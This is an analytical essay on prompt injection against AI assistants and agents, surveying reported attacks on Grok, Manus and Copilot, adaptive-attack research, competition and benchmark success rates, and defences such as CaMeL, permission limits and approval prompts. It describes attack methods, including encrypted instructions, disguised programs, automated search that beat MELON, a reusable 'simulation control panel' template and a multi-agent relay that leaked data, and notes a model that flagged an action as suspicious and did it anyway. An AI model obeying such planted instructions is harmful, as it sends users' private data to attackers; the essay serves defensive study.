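The August attack on Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, needed much less access. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, put encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted and followed the instructions, sending the user's chats and other personal information to an address the attacker controlled. Filters missed the attack because they scanned the page before Grok decrypted the instructions, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting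 malicious prompts* (2026). The attack still worked on 20 August. The stolen chats were already in Grok, so a user who never connects a mailbox can still have all three parts of the trifecta.

In October 2026 TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported on a test of Manus, an agent that can read Gmail and run code. Researchers at Salt Labs first emailed it an ordinary hidden instruction, which it flagged as malicious. They then emailed it a small program disguised in an unusual format. Manus decoded the program and ran it before warning the user. The program was harmless, but the test showed that a stranger could run code in the agent's environment by sending an email. Salt Labs says the flaw has been fixed.

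### How much access people grant

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the beginning of 2026, ordinary people began letting agents manage calendars, read and write files, control browsers and run scripts. The journalist who wrote it has covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of giving agents this access, but she now has them sort her email and fill out expense reports.

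The most detailed figures come from a 2026 consumer report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, which TechRadar quotes:

| What consumers have let agents access | Share |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browsers | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendars | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic and gains if people adopt agents. TechRadar also doesn't say whether Menlo's percentages refer to all consumers or only to those who use agents. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. If both surveys are roughly right, Menlo's percentages must refer to agent users, or the two surveys define an agent very differently. If they refer to agent users, about 3% of US adults have given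 an agent access to their email (36% of 8%), and fewer than 2% have given one access to their financial accounts. That would still be millions of people.

Willingness is higher than use, as the 40% in Rijo's title suggests, but many people remain reluctant. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy as a leading reason. It also describes adoption as concentrated among higher-income and white-collar users. Attackers may care more about who these users are than about the average adoption rate, because these users have more to steal and often work with their employers' data.

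Webster (2026) writes in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that consumers hand over control "one key at a time", and that experience with AI helps predict who is ready first. If so, access will grow as people get used to assistants, even if nobody decides to hand over everything at once.

The evidence for companies is weaker. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts enterprise spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. The page carries a banner congratulating Anthropic from "your partners at Menlo Ventures", so the firm clearly has an interest. Spending is also a poor measure of access, because an expensive chatbot may read only public manuals while a cheap agent may be connected to a small firm's entire mailbox. A survey of which systems companies' agents can read and change would be much more useful, if it came from someone who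 neither sells to these companies nor invests in AI.

### Access without a successful attack

Even if all of this is true, one could object that attackers can't necessarily exploit an assistant's access. An assistant with access to a bank account may have permission only to view the balance. Companies also fix flaws that researchers report, and the researchers' demonstrations don't harm anyone.

The demonstrations support the point about permissions. In Claude for Chrome, an approval box requires the user's consent before a fake click can reach their mail. But the box only helps if people leave it on and read each request. Anthropic offered a setting without it because constant approval makes an agent less useful. Varonis advises organisations to check whether each connection is necessary, and users to connect only services they actively use. This would reduce the possible damage without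 relying on anyone's attention.

The record on fixes is mixed. Willison wrote in 2025 that companies had promptly fixed almost all the attacks on his list, usually by closing the way out. Several of the later cases took longer:

| Product | Researchers told the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | Fix in May 2025 |
| Copilot Personal | December 2025 | Patch on 18 August 2026 |
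| Claude for Chrome | 21 May 2026 | No patch by 14 July 2026 |
| Grok | June 2026 | Still leaking data on 20 August 2026 |

A mailbox left open for eight months gives attackers a long time to find the same link. Closing one route by which data can leave doesn't close the others, and Varonis found three separate one-click flaws in Copilot products within a year. People who combine tools from different makers are worse off, because no single company can fix the combination. But a flaw does no damage if no criminal finds it, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the August attack.

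The lack of victims matters most for estimates of frequency. Researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely the ones that fail, so a list of demonstrations can't show how often an average attack would succeed. Many researchers also work for companies that sell protection. When Varonis broke into Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise in June, it called the flaw critical, while Microsoft rated it medium, at 6.5 out of 10, because the victim had to click on a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports both ratings. Microsoft has a product to defend, but its reason is sound, since an attack that needs a click will catch fewer people than one that needs only an email. Anyone who does click could still have emails, security codes and confidential files stolen.

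The premise still holds despite the objection because it is about what an attacker could gain, not how often attacks succeed. Trend Micro notes that without an agent, a planted instruction can stay in a database row forever without doing anything. Once an agent reads that row and can change the table, the instruction's success depends largely on whether the model obeys it.

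## Whether models can learn to ignore planted instructions

The forecast can be right only if models keep obeying at least some planted instructions. The argument that they will starts from how language models handle text, but a large improvement in test results since 2025 suggests they may not.

### Why programmers could fix databases

David C contrasts the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose a shop's website has a box for looking up customers by name. A badly written site pastes whatever the visitor types into a command and sends that command to the database. A visitor can type a name, the punctuation that ends a name, and then a command of their own, which the database will also run. In the worst case, the visitor can copy or change everything the shop has stored.

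Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. The site sends the database a command with a gap where the visitor's name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a name, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, which made it rare.

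A language model has no such gap, because instructions and data reach it in a single sequence of tokens. For this reason David C thinks developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model.

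Even a model with separate channels for instructions and data would face a second difficulty, because people want assistants to act on what they read. If Ana asks hers to do whatever her accountant's latest email says, a sentence in that email really is an instruction. Whether a sentence counts as data depends on what Ana meant, a problem that doesn't arise with databases. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and traces every attack on tool use in them to misplaced trust in whoever is giving the instructions.

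A model without a guaranteed separation between instructions and other text won't necessarily fail often. An office clerk reads both customers' letters and the manager's notes, but rarely empties the till because a customer writes to ask for the money, though clerks do fall for good forgeries. The model's failure rate will probably never be exactly zero, but tests are needed to find out whether it is one in three or one in a million.

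### Training, marking and filtering

The most ambitious defence is to train the model to rank its sources of instructions. Developers show it many conversations in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. How well this works depends on the examples, since a model trained only on clumsy attacks may still obey a more skilful one.

Marking takes less work because it doesn't change the model. The application separates fetched text from instructions and tells the model which is which. Microsoft's version is called spotlighting. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the fetched text so that the model still follows it.

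A third option is a classifier, usually a much smaller model, that checks the assistant's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It has little context to work with, so it may not be able to tell whether an email asking the assistant to forward a file to a colleague is routine or an attempt at theft. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

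### Attackers who adapt

For years, researchers mostly tested defences against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, but some guard against users who want forbidden answers.

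Their main attack on assistants was an automated search. One language model wrote candidate texts, which the researchers inserted into the data that a simulated office assistant fetched. Another model scored how close each text had come to working, and the first model used the scores to write better versions, for up to 800 queries per test case. For comparison, the researchers ran a single ready-made attack text on the same tasks. The table gives some of the results, and its last column leaves out cases where the search never succeeded.

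| Model and defence | Ready-made attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, trained to resist | 5% | 96% | 37 |

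A developer who tested GPT-5 Mini only with the ready-made text would have recorded a perfect score, but the search broke the model in three cases out of four. PIGuard did better than most defences, but with it switched on, the assistant completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

The MELON defence runs the agent twice. In the second run, the agent is only asked to summarise what its tools returned. If it makes the same tool calls as in the first run, MELON attributes them to planted text. The search got past MELON 76% of the time on one model. When the researchers gave the search a description of the defence, it began writing instructions that told the agent not to make those calls during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

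Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

These results are hard to dismiss as marketing, because most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, so they gave the attacker generous resources and plenty of feedback, including a classifier's confidence score in some tests. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant gets nothing like that. Juliette Pluto, a co-author of the paper, was also one of the sceptics in the 2025 poll. Those views are consistent, because the defences could be breakable even if few people were breaking them.

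Zhu, Dong and colleagues found in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) that weaker models fail even when nobody adapts the attack. They put nine open models, which anyone can download and run, in charge of a simulated bank account. They combined 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four styles of attack into 576 test cases. Without a defence, the models carried out the attacker's action in 82% to 100% of cases. In about 6% of the cases where it was hijacked, one model wrote that something looked suspicious or that it should not proceed, then carried out the action anyway.

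The researchers then tried six defences, including spotlighting, sandwiching and a second model acting as judge. On Qwen3-14B, the most resistant of the nine models, all six slightly raised the hijack rate. Sandwiching raised it by one percentage point, or six cases, which could easily be chance. Spotlighting raised it by almost seven points, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added text distracts the model. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, contestants succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting than without it (44% versus 29%), but less often against Grok 4 (3% versus 11%).

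Detecting attacks from the model's internal activity worked better. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity, recorded just as the model read a tool's result. On Qwen3-8B, the classifier caught 97% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. However, it was trained and tested on the same styles of attack, so an adaptive attacker might evade it more often. A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for everyday use. If one session in a million contains an attack, as in the earlier example, the classifier would raise about 50,000 false alarms for each real attack.

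### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest public test so far is a three-week competition run by the security firm Gray Swan and sponsored by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant for urgent emails, and the attacker has to hide text in a marketing email that makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted as successful only if the model's final answer gave the user no hint of what had happened.

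Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of any model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. They succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and against Opus in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Two models with similar scores on a hard science exam could differ widely in how often attacks succeeded, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute mainly to how each company trains its models.

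The paper describes these rates as an upper bound, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker has to guess both. But the secrecy rule lowers the measured rates. If an assistant forwards a confidential letter and then mentions it in the summary, the competition records the attack as a failure, even though the letter has already been sent.

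The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker therefore can't practise on a free model and expect the result to work on the best one. But a skilled attacker can reuse a successful attack widely. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

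### The rates developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table lists these rates alongside two Gemini results from Gray Swan's rerun.

| Model | Test | Tries | Attacks that succeeded | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | Unclear |
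| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | No, ready-made attacks |
| Claude Opus 5 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | No, ready-made attacks |
| GPT-5.5 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.8% | No, ready-made attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | New Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | No, ready-made attacks |
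| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per try | 3.77% | Automated attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per try | 0.21% | Automated attacks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rerun of competition attacks | 1 | 45% | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rerun of competition attacks | 1 | 16% | No |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on the new Gray Swan benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate against OpenAI's attacker. The rate for Astra is calculated from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks.

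Rows can be compared only if they come from the same test and allow the same number of tries. The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 are not comparable, because attackers had 100 tries for the first figure and 15 for the second, and the attacks were different. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, replaced the old one because Claude models were scoring close to the maximum on it. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for the same reason. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, a near-perfect score on an old test is weak evidence of safety.

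The remaining comparisons show progress. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against Opus 4.8. Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor. But progress has been uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

OpenAI's gain may be partly due to a change in how it trains its models. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that in earlier research on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks kept failing, but it helped to generate new attacks against the model while it was still learning. OpenAI now does roughly this by training its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. But it also used GPT-Red's evaluations to measure the improvement, so Astra's score partly reflects practice against the same attacker.

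Which model looks safest can depend on the test. Sol was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red, with an attack success rate of 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. But it was the most resistant of the three on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Anthropic published the comparison in which its own models perform best, so the result calls for some caution. However, it developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes, and Claude also came first in the public competition, whose report has co-authors from OpenAI and Meta.

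An assistant's vulnerability to planted instructions depends as much on what it is doing as on which model it runs on. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a computer by viewing the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although browser agents once looked especially exposed. If these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 will meet, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result. But they are not a random sample of the attacks people will invent next year. The attack described earlier that forges the punctuation between pieces of data contains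 no instruction, so a model that ignores every planted instruction could still be vulnerable to it.

### What repeated tries do to a low rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques, and describes this as a meaningful risk. Even at that rate, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed.

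Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each has a 0.2% chance, that falls to about 18%, and the attacker would need roughly 350 tries for an even chance.

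The published results allow a check on the formula:

| Model and test | One try | After more tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, new Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, new Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

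In every case, the attacker does worse than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are impossible to break and each try has a 2% chance of success in the other half. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. Trying similar texts also makes the attacker do worse than predicted, because if one fails, the next probably will too.

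Learning can instead make attackers more successful than the formula predicts, because someone who sees why a text failed can write a better one. The hundredth try may have much better odds than the first. The ready-made text had a measured success rate of 0% against GPT-5 Mini, so the formula predicts no successes however long the attacker keeps going, but the adaptive search broke the model in 75% of cases. In Gray Swan's competition, successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace as attempts increased, and for some models they jumped when someone found a template that worked widely. The success rate for a single try can therefore be badly misleading when attackers learn as they go, though the formula is a decent guide when they send unrelated texts blindly.

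Defenders can also learn from attempted attacks. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that failed tool calls can expose them while they do. If a company spots the tenth of 100 attempts and blocks the sender, it stops the remaining 90.

### What a low rate costs an attacker

Falling success rates may make prompt injection impractical for most criminals. If a contestant took five minutes over each attempt, one success against Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken about an hour, and one against Opus 4.5 about 17 hours. Contestants also had advantages that criminals lack, such as seeing the conversation and getting quick feedback. Someone who has to email real targets and wait for a result that may never come will often do better by sending fake invoices.

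But Ana's attacker can open an account with the same assistant, test attacks on a mailbox there, and send Ana only one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 therefore applies to untested attacks, and one that has already worked may succeed closer to half the time. It would probably do worse in Ana's mailbox, which holds different messages and may give the assistant different rules. The assistant's provider might also notice the tests, since they run on its servers, but an attacker can test against an open model on their own computer.

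An attacker also has to spend those seventeen hours only once. After finding a text that works, they can send it to thousands of people until the developer trains the weakness away. A few hundred tries is also little work for someone who wants to rob a particular company or put a worm into a popular software package. Automation seems to reduce the work further, since an automated search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in a median of 13 queries.

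No model is immune to planted instructions, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But for attacks to become routine, enough assistants must also remain easy enough to be worth attacking. The best models are becoming harder to attack quite fast, and if all assistants ran on them, routine attacks would depend largely on skilled and patient attackers.

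Not all AI assistants run on the best models. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5 on the same benchmark in the same month, and the open models that Zhu and colleagues tested followed most of the planted instructions they read. A small firm that connects one of those open models to its mailbox, perhaps because it is free and keeps the data on site, gains nothing from Anthropic's or OpenAI's progress. An attacker can reach such firms without identifying them by emailing the same hidden instruction to ten thousand addresses.

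## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Developers can assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and design the rest of the assistant so that this does little harm. This is the best argument against the forecast, because it holds even if models never get better at ignoring planted instructions. If it is right, the third premise fails, because restrictions on assistants would compensate for the model's weakness.

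The most ambitious attempt so far is CaMeL, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen whose designers claimed strong guarantees. He liked that it doesn't add more AI to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send a signed contract to a new supplier. The address is in the supplier's latest email.

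1. The planner, a model that sees Ana's request but none of her mail, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the email, finds the address in it, gets the contract and sends it to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the email. It attaches tags to the email which, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, record where a piece of data came from and who may read it.
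3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner. The address keeps the email's tags because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that someone wrote in advance for that tool. The policy checks the recipient, the contract and their tags, then allows or refuses the action. If the address isn't one that Ana already trusts, the assistant can ask her.

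If the supplier's email contains a hidden order to forward the lawyer's letter, the second model may well try to follow it. But that model can't search or send anything, and the program has no line that forwards the letter. The attacker would do better to plant a false address for the contract, because the program already has a line that sends the contract. In 2023 Willison proposed separating the two models, but his design would have sent the contract to the false address. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to prevent this.

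In the original attack on her inbox, Ana only asked for a summary of her unread mail. CaMeL's program would fetch the messages, have the second model summarise them and show her the result. The attacker's note would still reach a model, which might follow it (step 4 of that attack). But the assistant would never search for the lawyer's letter or forward it (steps 5 and 6). CaMeL doesn't need a policy to block the forwarding, because nothing in the program sends mail.

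The attacker could still corrupt the summary, for example by having it describe a fake invoice as verified. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a document with a hidden instruction to forward a file to an outside address. The assistant repeats the instruction in its summary, and an employee follows it. CaMeL is also little help in the earlier case where Ana tells her assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email says.

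### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software, with instructions planted by an attacker. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. Tallam and Miller put the completion rate at 67%, though their citation for CaMeL points to a different paper.

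Later tests found greater drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. The paper also proposes a rival agent called Randori, so the researchers had some reason to make CaMeL look bad. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used one system to test both its own policies, which are based on where data came from, and those from FIDES, another design that separates planning from reading.

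| Test | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Its own policies | 62.5% | Below 1% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES policies | 33.2% | Below 1% |

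In the banking tests, planning before reading stopped almost all the attacks by itself. Adding the policies stopped the rest, but reduced the number of tasks the assistant completed from 32 to 18 out of 48. Some of the lost tasks are ones people want an assistant for, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it. A strict policy blocks that payment because an attacker could have written the file that contains the payment details.

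Switching the policies off is still risky. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call any of its tools, depending on what the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose the action, which the design was supposed to prevent.

Randori lets the planner decide, before it sees any outside data, that the program may use certain untrusted data in a sensitive action. This makes tasks such as paying the bill possible again. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori replaced the contents of a payment file with a malicious request. No rule about where data came from can distinguish a real bill from a forged one that arrives in the same file. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested Randori only on the banking tasks, so it may do worse on others.

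Even without policies, planning is hard because the planner has to write code that handles an email or a database record before anyone has looked at it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. They tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of professional tasks, and it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and about 27 points for the other three. If this trend continues, the protection will lower completion less as models improve.

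On a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, the same researchers found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so adding it made no difference to that model's result, though the researchers warn that cleverer attacks might still have worked. Better wording helped attackers get past the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, but it doesn't help much against CaMeL because it can't add a line to a program that is already written.

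### Several agents, or a screen

The remaining 0.2% came from a gap between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the work. They asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator safely handled the database text as data, but then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner trusted the request as if it came from a user, so the details went to both the colleague and the outsider.

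Their repair gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. After that change, no attacks succeeded, and the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. So the gap can be closed with a fairly small loss of performance, but only if every agent in the chain uses the same protocol. A company that connects agents from different makers can't count on that.

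CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner can't see the screen and has to plan for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each possibility. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The best version kept 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction.

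An attacker can still choose which branch of a program runs. Many of the programs begin by looking for a cookie notice to dismiss, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it, as its plan directed, and was taken to an attacker's site. A policy is little help here because, unlike sending an email, a click can have different effects depending on where it lands, such as dismissing a notice or deleting a file.

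### Simpler limits

Most assistants don't use anything like CaMeL, but developers can limit the damage in more familiar ways, most simply by granting fewer permissions. If Ana had already read the lawyer's letter, her assistant could not have found it through a connector that opened only unread messages. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Someone has to decide that for each tool, and Tallam and Miller point out that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools.

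Sandboxing, or running an agent's code in isolation, protects the computer the code runs on. But as Tallam and Miller note, a planted instruction can still make a sandboxed agent email private data to an outsider if the agent is allowed to send email.

A list of permitted destinations limits where a hijacked assistant can send data. Developers who give OpenAI's coding agent Codex internet access can restrict it to chosen domains and to certain kinds of request. But the list protects data only if the services on it are safe. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot got data out through an approved Microsoft address that would fetch other pages.

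User approval can stop almost any harmful action that the user notices. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design that also makes sure the assistant does what the user approved. It ties each approval to the exact request, so if a hijacked assistant changes an email's recipient after approval, the part of the system that sends email refuses to send it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines these limits into a rule of thumb based partly on the lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

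- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's rule covers changes as well as communication, so it also applies to attacks like the one on Salesforce's Einstein, which corrupted customer records without sending anything out.

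Meta applies the rule to an inbox assistant much like Ana's. Her assistant would be of little use to her if it couldn't read strangers' mail or private data, so the realistic choice is to let it email only trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. This would have stopped the theft of the lawyer's letter without affecting the summaries.

Some useful agents don't fit the rule. Meta mentions background processes, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It also says that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as misinformation in an answer. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere acknowledging that the designs they recommend deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Many people want a general-purpose assistant because it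 can attempt such tasks.

### Limits in commercial products

Google combines several kinds of defence in Workspace, its office software, where the Gemini model can work with Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules for asking users to confirm actions, cleaning up web addresses and controlling which tools can run after one another. A central policy engine applies the rules, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also uses classifiers, other language models and extra training for Gemini.

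Google keeps these defences current by collecting attacks from its own testers, automated searches, paid outside researchers and public reports. It generates variations on these attacks, retrains the defences, and then simulates attacks on Workspace with and without each change. Gavish says attacks now succeed less often but doesn't publish the rates.

Several layers of defense can be much stronger than one, but multiplying their failure rates can make a system look much safer than it is. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. However, an attacker can design a single attack to pass all of them. EchoLeak, for example, got past a classifier, a link filter and a block on outside images.

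OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more drastic limit, in the form of an optional setting. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting restricts browsing to saved copies of pages and limits or switches off Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors, file downloads and images in answers. These restrictions would block methods researchers have demonstrated for stealing data from ChatGPT, such as an invisible image or a web address that Deep Research visited. They also remove much of what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. Administrators at companies that rely on connected apps can allow particular apps and actions within them, which restores some usefulness but also some risk.

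### Whether the limits stay on

These limits work only if people use them, and many probably won't. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". Ana probably wouldn't switch it on, since she connected her mailbox so that the assistant could read it.

Approval has a different problem, because users who get many requests may stop reading them carefully. Suppose Ana's assistant asks for her approval 20 times a day. Over 250 working days she would see 5,000 requests, perhaps one of which comes from an attacker. If she reads one request in ten carefully, she will probably approve the attack. CaMeL's developers list this fatigue among its limitations, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Experts have such lapses too. Willison mentions the security researcher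 Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged.

Asking for approval less often would help. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an assistant read public or openly shared information without asking, requiring a quick confirmation before it moves a file to a shared folder, and requiring stronger approval before it sends an email or transfers money. Ana might then see a few important requests a day and actually read them. But someone still has to sort every action into the right group, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and still doesn't fully understand the permission system for Amazon's cloud service.

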